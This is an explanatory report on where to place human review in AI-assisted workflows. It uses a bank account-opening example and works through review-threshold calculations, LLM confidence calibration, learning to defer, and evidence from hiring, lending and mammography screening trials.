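The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, written by the law firm Bird & Bird ATMD about the first version. In a parliamentary reply in May, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), said firmly that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, but it called the framework guidance, and still did in August. The rules may tighten, since the government is reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents,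 according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

### Early steps that shape later ones

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that FMEA starts from individual components and how each can fail. A team that goes through the map this way can also underrate a step that does little harm itself but determines what happens later.

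In *LawFlow*, Das, Le and colleagues (2025) recorded law students playing lawyers who helped clients set up small businesses, with computer science students playing the clients. The researchers looked for "meta-decision points", where a choice can reframe the task or affect the final document. They measured how long the students spent on each step and how often it lay on the paths connecting other steps, and asked students which decisions they considered most critical.

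Early steps ranked high on the measure of connecting paths. Taking notes was among the top three steps in seven of the ten scenarios, and questioning the client was in four. Das and colleagues also count choosing the legal form and reviewing the final agreement among the influential points.

This is a reason to doubt the common practice of having a person review the AI's work at the end. A senior lawyer reviewing a well-drafted agreement can't easily tell that nobody asked whether one founder plans to leave next year. The students wanted AI to point out gaps during the early steps and to review their work as they drafted. At both stages, a person does the work and the AI checks it, which reverses the usual arrangement.

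The study is small, and its scenarios were deliberately simple. The students also followed the researchers' task plan, so a step's position in that plan partly explains its score. The measures show how much a step influences others, not how often people or AI get it wrong. The idea still applies to the bank. A misread date of birth harms nobody at registration, so the team should rate that error by the worst result it can lead to later.

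X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software, says in another of IMDA's case studies that it keeps human checkpoints at key stages such as shortlisting, where most applicants are rejected, and final selection. Recruiters see matching scores and the reasons for the ranking, and can override the recommendations. X0PA also trains them on the agents' known weaknesses, such as misinterpreting unusual careers.

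It makes sense to put a person at both stages, but the shortlisting checkpoint protects only the applicants the recruiter considers. Suppose the agent misreads an unusual career and ranks the applicant 300th out of 500. A recruiter who looks only at the top 40 will not catch the mistake, even though she was trained to look for mistakes like it. The account comes from X0PA, which sells the product, and includes no figures on overrides or missed candidates.

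### Six checkpoints in the design project

Jalali also uses the word "checkpoint", but his six AI-decision checkpoints are moments in the *design project* when the people developing the process decide whether and how to use AI. They aren't steps in the running process, so no applicant's case waits at one.

| Checkpoint | What the design team decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Which parts of the process are plausible candidates for AI | A register of candidates, with risks and expected effects on time, cost, quality and flexibility |
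| 2. Discovery | Where each candidate would fit into the current process, and whom it would affect | A map of the current process, with notes on possible approvals and escalation |
| 3. Analysis | How well the process performs before any change | A baseline of waiting times, workloads and bottlenecks |
| 4. Redesign | Whether a version with AI beats the baseline, and under which conditions | A comparison of simulated designs, including some without AI |
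| 5. Implementation | Whether the available software can carry out the design | A record of workarounds, thresholds, escalation rules and human decision points |
| 6. Monitoring | Whether the AI behaves as intended and adds value | An evaluation based on event logs, which feeds back into identification |

Most of the five-stage procedure fits into checkpoints 1 to 4, but the team has to return to it afterwards. Several of Jalali's student groups had drawn a fraud-screening path at checkpoint 4. When they built it, they discovered a failure mode that wasn't on their list. Their language model didn't reliably produce output in the required structure, so they added an explicit human approval.

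The baseline also changed the students' priorities. Several groups had expected the email agent to halve the total time per case, but their simulations showed that faster registration would only move the waiting to the fraud investigators. Many groups then downgraded the email agent from high to medium priority, on condition that they also redesigned the fraud check.

All this evidence comes from one course, in which 24 groups were still active when Jalali wrote about it. He designed the checkpoints, taught the course and judged the work. He had no comparison group, and the students had not yet taken the exam, so he presents the results as exploratory. They suggest that students can follow the sequence and revise their plans as they do. We don't yet know whether the sequence would help a real bank choose better decision points.

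### The bank's process, step by step

Before deciding which steps need a person, the bank should move fraud screening ahead of account activation, as many student groups planned to do. The ratings below assume this new order. They are judgments, and a real team might disagree with some of them.

| Step | Main failure | Harm | Can the bank undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
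| Email agent registers the request | Wrong data enter both checks | Medium | Yes, before activation | The customer would | Customer confirms; clerk handles unreadable forms |
| Software fetches the credit score | The service fails | Low | Yes | At once | None |
| Bank refuses for poor credit | A reliable customer loses out | High | Partly | Only if the customer complains | Credit investigator, before the refusal |
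| Screening agent flags an applicant | An honest customer falls under suspicion | High | Partly | An investigator could | Fraud investigator, before activation |
| Screening agent clears an applicant | A fraudster gets an account | High | Not once money leaves | Rarely | None for each case; a sample afterwards |
| Software activates the account | Wrong settings | Low | Yes | Soon | None |
| Software notifies the customer | A confusing message | Low | No | The customer would | None |
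| Bank reports a customer to the police | An innocent person faces an investigation | Very high | No | Too late | Fraud investigator approves |
| Customer withdraws | Software accepts a withdrawal too late | Medium | Partly | Soon | None; a fixed rule applies |

At **registration**, the customer is the person best able to spot an error. The bank can send back the extracted details and wait for confirmation, which adds a human decision without using any staff time. The clerk decides only about forms that the agent can't read. At Bank of Singapore, where agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, staff review the agents' work once the agents have assessed the income documents, and also approve the final memo. A private bank can probably afford these two checks for each client more easily than a retail bank can.

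The bank separates fetching a credit score, which is mechanical and fails visibly, from refusing someone because of the score. The credit investigator decides on every proposed refusal, with enough information and authority to depart from the score, which also helps meet the legal minimum. Applicants with good scores continue automatically because they still have to go through the fraud check.

The case for human review is strongest when the screening agent **flags an applicant**. A mistake there can deny an honest person an account. In the invented figures, only 50 of every 1,000 applications are flagged, and an investigator with the file and the guidebooks can often tell a false alarm from a real fraud.

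The applicants whom the agent clears are the hardest case. Clearing a fraudster does serious harm, the money may be gone for good, and nobody complains. On the ratings alone, a person should look at every file, but that would bring back the manual process the bank wants to replace. Sampling only partly solves the problem. If investigators open 50 of the 950 unflagged files at random, they have about a 5% chance of picking the missed fraudster's file. Over many months, though, sampling lets the bank estimate how many fraudsters the agent misses.

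A better protection is to make the failure less harmful. The bank could cap outgoing transfers from new accounts for the first few weeks, so that a missed fraudster can steal less and the bank has time to notice. This may do more good than adding another reviewer, and it also works at night.

**Activation and notification** follow from decisions already made, and the messages use fixed templates, so a second approval would only repeat the first. **Police reports** get their own approval, even though the bank's redesign plan proposes automating them, because nobody can take back an accusation once the police have it. For **withdrawals**, the regulation sets a clear cut-off, which ordinary software can apply without an AI agent or a person. IMDA also notes that fixed workflows suit some uses better than agents.

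### Would a person at every step be safer?

Adding a person to every step doesn't necessarily catch more mistakes, because each check takes time and reviewers may be less careful when they know others are checking too. A cautious manager might still want a person at every step, since each extra check seems to add another chance to catch a mistake and nobody wants to explain after a fraud why the bank skipped one.

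Suppose 1,000 people apply each month, ten of them fraudsters, and the agent flags 50 files, including nine of the fraudsters'. A careful fraud review takes 30 minutes, and the two investigators have 300 working hours a month between them. Reviewing the flagged files would take 25 hours. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 500, so the investigators would either fall further behind every month or cut every review, including those of the flagged files, to 18 minutes. Full review would give them a chance to catch the fraudster the agent missed. But if rushing made them overlook two of the ten, the bank would let in more fraudsters than if they had reviewed only the flagged files and caught all nine.

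Delays grow faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average wait equals the average review time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 30 minutes, the average wait is two hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and nine and a half hours at 95%. The bank's fraud queue already ran near full capacity in the students' simulations, so even a small extra duty there could add days of waiting for customers, nearly all of whom are honest.

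Adding reviewers can also make each one less careful. If one reviewer catches 60% of errors and a second independently catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. But if the first relies on the second and catches only 40%, and the second assumes the file is already clean and catches only 20% of the rest, together they catch 52%, less than the 60% that one careful reviewer would catch alone. These numbers are invented, and it would take experiments to find out how people behave in practice, but the example illustrates why a second signature helps only if the second person actually checks the file. For the same reason, the bank should include its human decision points in the failure analysis. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists automation bias and unclear escalation paths among the conditions that affect whether an organisation detects and contains technical failures.

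The manager's argument is much stronger for rare actions that nobody can undo. The bank might file a handful of police reports a month, and two careful approvals for each would take little time. The argument is also reasonable while an agent is new. The bank could have investigators review every application in a small pilot, compare their decisions with the agent's, and stop reviewing a group of cases only once the results justify it.

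## Setting the threshold that sends a case to a human

Once the bank has measured in a pilot how often the AI gets each group of cases wrong, it can work out which groups are worth a reviewer's time. It needs a routing threshold, the estimated error probability above which a case goes to a person. Cases that the law requires a person to decide go to a person regardless of the threshold.

### When a review pays for itself

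Let *p* be the probability that the AI's output is wrong, *C* the cost of an error and *k* the cost of one review, including the delay. Let *r* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct.

If nobody reviews the case, the expected cost is *pC*. If someone does, the bank always pays *k*, and an error gets through only if the AI makes one and the reviewer misses it. The expected cost is then *k* + *p*(1 − *r*)*C*. Review is the cheaper option when

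*p* × *r* × *C* > *k*, which is the same as *p* > *k*/(*rC*).

Suppose an error costs 2,000 euros, a review costs 20 euros and reviewers catch 70% of errors. The threshold is then an error probability of 20/(0.7 × 2,000), or about 1.4%. If reviewers catch only 30%, it rises to about 3.3%. Each review is worth less when reviewers miss more errors, so the bank should send them fewer cases until it raises the catch rate, although a manager may want to send more.

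The same prices support the earlier fraud-screening choices. The agent is wrong about 41 of the 50 applicants it flags, so *p* is 82%. Reviewing them saves money if turning away an honest customer costs more than about 35 euros. One of the 950 unflagged applicants is a fraudster, so *p* is about 0.1%. Reviewing all of them saves money only if a missed fraudster costs more than about 27,000 euros, which is unlikely if the bank caps transfers from new accounts.

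*C* is often the hardest number to set. A bank that wrongly refuses an honest applicant loses little, but the applicant may spend months without an account. If the bank counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold too high for errors that mostly hurt other people.

The derivation also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. In practice they sometimes do, for example by refusing an honest customer whom the AI had cleared. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that reviewers change into wrong ones, and suppose these errors also cost *C*. A review then adds an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*fC*, and the condition becomes

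*p* > (*k* + *fC*)/((*r* + *f*)*C*).

An *f* of just 1% doubles the threshold from 1.4% to 2.8%. Below about 1.4%, reviews would do more harm than good even if they were free. Such a small *f* matters because nearly all outputs near the threshold are correct, so reviewers have far more chances to spoil a correct output than to fix a wrong one.

### Chow's reject option

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described a related, older rule from pattern recognition. It is the best rule for a system that can decline to classify an input, an ability researchers call the reject option. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in a modern form. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, the system should reject whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − *c* or less.

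Chow's rule is the review rule with a perfect reviewer, so *r* = 1 and *c* = *k*/*C*. In the example, *c* is 1%, so a bank that used Chow's rule would review some cases that aren't worth a fallible reviewer's time.

The system doesn't need an exact probability for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and *c* = 0.2, where the system should accept the positive answer if its probability is above 80%. Whether the probability is 88% or 96% makes no difference, so the bank's scores have to be accurate mainly around the threshold.

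A threshold on *p* catches ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the model cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. The estimate of *p* may be wrong for a novel case, so the bank could add a separate filter that sends, say, an unfamiliar type of residence permit straight to the clerk, whatever confidence the email agent would have reported.

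### When more cases qualify than people can review

A larger bank might have 1,000 cases a day, of which 300 exceed the threshold. At 10 minutes each, those 300 cases need 50 hours of review. Five reviewers with six hours each have 30 hours, enough for 180 cases. The other 120 join a backlog each day, so after five working days 600 customers are waiting.

The threshold must be high enough that fewer than 180 cases exceed it, because reviewers with no spare time can't catch up after a busy hour. The table extends the earlier calculation from one reviewer to five who share a queue, with review times that vary randomly around 10 minutes. The waits are long-run averages in working time.

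| Cases sent per day | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 162 | 90% | 15 minutes |
| 171 | 95% | 35 minutes |
| 178 | 99% | Almost 3 hours |
| 180 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 171 to 178 cases a day adds more than two hours to the average wait. A bank that wants quick answers should plan for about 160 cases a day.

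The bank should choose those 160 cases by *p* × *r* × *C*, because *p* alone ignores how much an error would cost. A 1% chance of a 50,000-euro error is worth more of a reviewer's time than a 10% chance of a 500-euro one. If every error costs 2,000 euros and the last case to make the list has a 3% chance of being wrong, reviewing it saves 42 euros on average. Reviewing any of the 140 cases left out would have saved between 20 and 42 euros on average, before subtracting the review's 20-euro cost. If the average net saving is 11 euros, the bank gives up about 1,540 euros a day, which is an argument for hiring four or five more reviewers.

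Cutting each review to six minutes would fit all 300 cases into 30 hours, but rushed reviewers would miss more errors, as in the fraud queue. If their catch rate fell from 70% to 40%, they would catch fewer errors across all 300 cases than by reviewing only the riskiest 180 without rushing. Safer ways to save time are to show the original form next to the extracted data or to lower *C* so that fewer cases need a review.

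Any limit the bank sets should apply to the time reviewers actually spend. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes such a cap for institutions that review submissions, points out the risk of admitting cases by their *estimated* review time and requiring reviewers to finish them all within the period. If the estimates are too low, reviewers will exceed the cap.

The threshold can also change during the day as the queue for human review grows or shrinks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for a language model backed by experts who review cases from a queue. A case goes to an expert if the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting the case causes in the queue. Only the riskiest cases join a long queue, and none can join a full one. In the paper's simulations with medical exam questions, this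 rule did much better than one that ignored the queue, as long as questions could pile up.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) makes a similar trade-off for social media posts among classification errors, harm from posts that nobody reviews, and delay.

A bank couldn't simply copy the moving threshold. Two identical applications might get different treatment at 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., and the software would let risky cases through without review when the queue was full. Saketos and colleagues also assume the experts are always right. If a person must make the decision, the case has to wait, however long the queue is.

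### Whether the AI's confidence is a probability

All these calculations depend on a good estimate of *p*. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 2% of the outputs given a 2% chance of error are wrong. A threshold of 1.4% is demanding because the score has to separate outputs that are right 99% of the time from those that are right 98% of the time.

A language model will give a percentage if asked, but it generates that percentage the same way as the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often those people are right.

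Measurements support some of this scepticism. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When predicting a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of success was 9.6%. On easy science and reading questions, nearly all were underconfident. Subtracting the average gap of nine points from every confidence score would therefore make the scores on easy questions less accurate.

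Newer models vary widely in how well their stated probabilities predict whether their answers are right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and computed a Brier score, the average of (*stated probability* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser. The score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

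Overconfidence comes partly from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this training. Accuracy rose, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened by about 16 percentage points when the models also used the usual chat format. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the identical answer presented as a user's. A designer can therefore present the output as the user's text before asking for a confidence score, which reduced overconfidence in the paper's tests.

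Small models' stated confidence can be even less useful for routing. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. If the email agent did this, no threshold on its stated confidence could pick out its mistakes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it examined contained well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that this information was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. A designer may get a better signal by running the model several times and measuring how often the answers agree, which is one of the signals Saketos and colleagues suggest.

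### Testing and correcting the score

The bank can test any of these signals on cases whose correct outcomes it knows and which nobody used to build the system. It groups the cases by stated confidence and counts the errors in each group. Here are invented results for 2,000 cases:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Wrong outputs | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 95% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
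| 80% | 400 | 40 | 10% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated confidence and measured accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of cases. Here it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10, or 3 percentage points.

Most of that comes from the 80% group, where it doesn't change who reviews the cases, because they exceed the 1.4% threshold whether their error rate is 20% or 10%. The small gap in the top group matters far more. If the bank accepts the stated confidence, those 1,000 cases have a 1% chance of error and skip review, but at the measured 3%, all of them should go to a person. The bank should therefore check the groups near its threshold before the average.

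The simplest correction is to replace each stated confidence with the measured error rate for its group. This makes the probabilities more accurate, but it can't separate the 30 wrong outputs from the 970 right ones with the same score. If 1,000 cases are too many to review, the bank needs another signal that better distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones.

Low thresholds also require large tests. To be 95% confident that a group's error rate is below 1.4%, the bank must test at least 213 randomly chosen cases from that group and find no errors, so a 200-question benchmark is too small even for one group.

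Testing has to continue after launch, but by then the bank mostly learns the right answer only for cases that people review. If the model happens to get the first few reviewed cases in a group right and the software stops sending that group to reviewers, the bank will get no evidence that stopping was a mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. The bank can also keep reviewing a random sample of cases below the threshold.

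Some error in the probabilities will remain, which weakens the argument for a single threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. The bank could, for example, use one threshold for credit refusals and another for approvals.

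### Learning to defer

So far, we have assumed the same catch rate for every case, but an investigator may be excellent at judging a small business owner's irregular income and poor at spotting a forged foreign passport. A method called learning to defer trains the routing rule on people's past answers as well as the model's, so that a case goes to a person when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

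Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the objective. For a case *x* with correct answer *y*, let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer and *m* the expert's. Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers to the expert and 0 if it doesn't. Training aims to minimise

E[(1 − *d*(*x*)) × 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + *d*(*x*) × 1(*m* ≠ *y*)],

where E is the average over cases and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The system thus counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it defers. The best rule is to defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. If deferral has a fixed cost instead, the objective reduces to the reject option.

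Suppose the model correctly decides 90% of cases involving business owners and 90% of those involving foreign passports, while the investigator correctly decides 97% of the business owner cases and 85% of the foreign passport cases. A confidence threshold would treat the two groups alike, but learning to defer would compare her accuracy with the model's and send her only the business owners. This comparison uses her accuracy when she decides the case herself, whereas a catch rate measures how often she corrects an output she has already seen.

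Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the correct answer and also rewards "defer" whenever the expert was right. The model can then specialise in cases that the expert handles badly. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, consider this risky in practice. If half the fraud team is off sick, the model has to decide the cases that its training allowed it to be weak on.

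Another approach trains the parts separately. One model estimates the right answer, another estimates how likely each analyst is to be correct, and a third component assigns cases within each analyst's daily capacity. The bank can change the capacities without retraining anything, and the method needs only one analyst's answer per past case. In simulated reviews of fraud alerts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The nine analysts were synthetic, so the result shows that the method can exploit differences between people if those differences exist and stay stable.

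People's accuracy changes over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over time and updates its estimate based on whether the expert's recent answers were right.

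Mou and colleagues' method raised overall accuracy on an image-labelling task by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, although 200 answers per person were too few to distinguish the smallest gain from chance. They also reported gains on chest X-rays, but there they had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

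Most of the gain came from the learned daily pattern, and withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets it only for the cases it defers. If it stops sending cases to a tired investigator, it gets no feedback to show when she has recovered. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets both a lower and an upper limit on people's share of the work. The lower limit would keep some feedback coming in.

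Changes in the cases are harder to handle than changes in the expert. Mou and colleagues assume that the relation between a case and its correct answer stays the same while the expert changes, but fraudsters deliberately break that assumption. Once they find a kind of application that the system decides without human review, they can send more like it, and the investigators who might have recognised the new scheme won't see those applications unless someone samples them.

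## Whether people catch errors at the point where they are placed

The threshold calculations used an invented catch rate of 70%. Researchers have measured what people do with wrong AI outputs in hiring, lending and medicine, and the results vary with the person's position in the workflow relative to the AI. Most experiments test only one position, so comparing their results also means comparing different professions, tasks and software.

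### A person who decides after the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on this arrangement, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played job and loan applicants by adding up numbers against the clock and choosing how much of an invested loan to pay back. The team used the results to train software that predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while a "fair" version left both out.

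Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, some without AI, some with the fair version and some with the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The researchers told them whether their software took gender and nationality into account.

The professionals followed the discriminatory software as readily as the fair software, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the software.

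This weak influence still changed who the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair software removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap, while the generic software reversed the gender gap in favour of men. The professionals' overrides did not cancel the software's bias, even though an override rate of about 45% would look like vigilant oversight on a manager's dashboard. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals rejected the advice partly to suit their own preferences.

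The experiment shows that a person who decides after the AI doesn't necessarily correct it. It can't show whether judging the applicants first would have helped, because everyone with AI support saw the applicants and the software's grades together. They also had no information that the software lacked, whereas a real recruiter can phone a referee. These experiments took place online, and the "job" was adding up numbers, although *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls them field experiments. That report is by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions.

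People followed biased advice more closely in a University of Washington experiment. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, four of them equally qualified and one unqualified. They chose first without AI, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, their choices reflected the bias in the advice. A bank therefore can't assume that its reviewers will tend to trust the AI, or that they will tend to distrust it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research suggesting that task difficulty and people's knowledge of AI affect which tendency is stronger.

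Outside the laboratory, reviewers also face heavy workloads and pressure from managers. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules on when to override, and the system presented its results in a way that was hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

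The EDPS gives no override rate for Poland and no estimate of how many categories were wrong. The case is good evidence that an organisation can remove in practice a power that people formally have, but it doesn't show how many errors the advisers would have caught with more time. A high rate of agreement with a system doesn't show how many errors people would catch either. For example, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases.

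*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. It found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen themselves. In a German study described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, five radiologists read images from 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial tools. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy, and some led to more false alarms.

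### An AI that decides how many people look

Breast cancer screening has produced better results with a different division of work. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to one in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

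The trial followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Screening either missed these cancers or could not yet detect them. The table combines these results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with detection figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the workload figure from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

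| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

In the trial, there were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. That is 12% fewer, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result doesn't support the claim of fewer missed cancers in Lund University's headline. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that limit.

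The improvement in sensitivity is clearer, and most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those cancers might never have harmed the patient. This long-standing concern about screening is greatest for non-invasive cancers, but sensitivity improved only for invasive ones.

MASAI assigned women to the two arrangements at random, so we can attribute the difference to the AI-supported workflow as a whole. The trial doesn't show how much came from concentrating the second readings on risky cases and how much from the marks on the images. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to isolating the AI's own contribution. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the study's radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read the images, so marks on the images can't have influenced those first readings. A high AI score sent the case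 to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected it. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer women called back for tests.

Using a score to decide who gets a second reader also leaves some cancers with only one reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied two versions of the same software to past Norwegian examinations. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, but the share for interval cancers barely changed. A software update can therefore change which cases get two readers without changing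 the process diagram.

A radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, and its results support giving fewer second readings to cases the AI considers safe. They don't support the bank's plan to open 50 files and leave 950 unread, because those 950 wouldn't get even a first reading.

### An AI that checks the person

In the German PRAIM study, the AI could also alert the radiologist after her own reading. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. A radiologist using the AI software read each examination without any marks on it. If she judged it unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" showed an alert and the suspicious area. She could then change her assessment or keep it.

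Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, this is what happened to the examinations that the AI considered highly suspicious:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI considered the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 |
| Radiologists recalled the woman for tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

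The radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, and 204 alerts, about one in 11, led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right, though follow-up over two to three years should show this.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, with no increase in recalls. This estimate needs more caution than MASAI's, because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Their worklist showed which examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and some radiologists read those in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. The AI group therefore contained too many easy cases, and the researchers had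 to replace their planned analysis with one that reweighted the data. Before reweighting, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the estimated gain depends on the correction. The result held up in several checks, including one with a placebo in place of the AI. Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was non-invasive.

With the safety net, the radiologist makes a first judgment before seeing the AI's marks, and Eisemann and colleagues argue that this limits automation bias. That is plausible, but PRAIM had no group that saw the marks first, so it didn't test whether the order matters.

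By contrast, radiologists saw the "normal" tag before they read the images. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others, which may be a sensible use of time but may also have made them less thorough. With the AI software, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The counts are small, and the radiologists' choice of software could explain the gap, so this is only weak evidence that the tag made cancers easier to overlook.

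At the bank, a safety net would let a fraud investigator reach her own view of a file before the agent pointed out, say, a phone number that appears in three other applications. In PRAIM, the alert appears only when the person finds nothing wrong. A bank that copied this rule would catch more fraudsters but would not help honest customers whom its investigators wrongly suspect, so it would want a second alert for those cases.

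### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's answers and could revise it.

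Radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once agreed with them on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who judged first. Most findings were absent from most dogs, so the cases where the AI flagged a finding are a clearer test. In those cases, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

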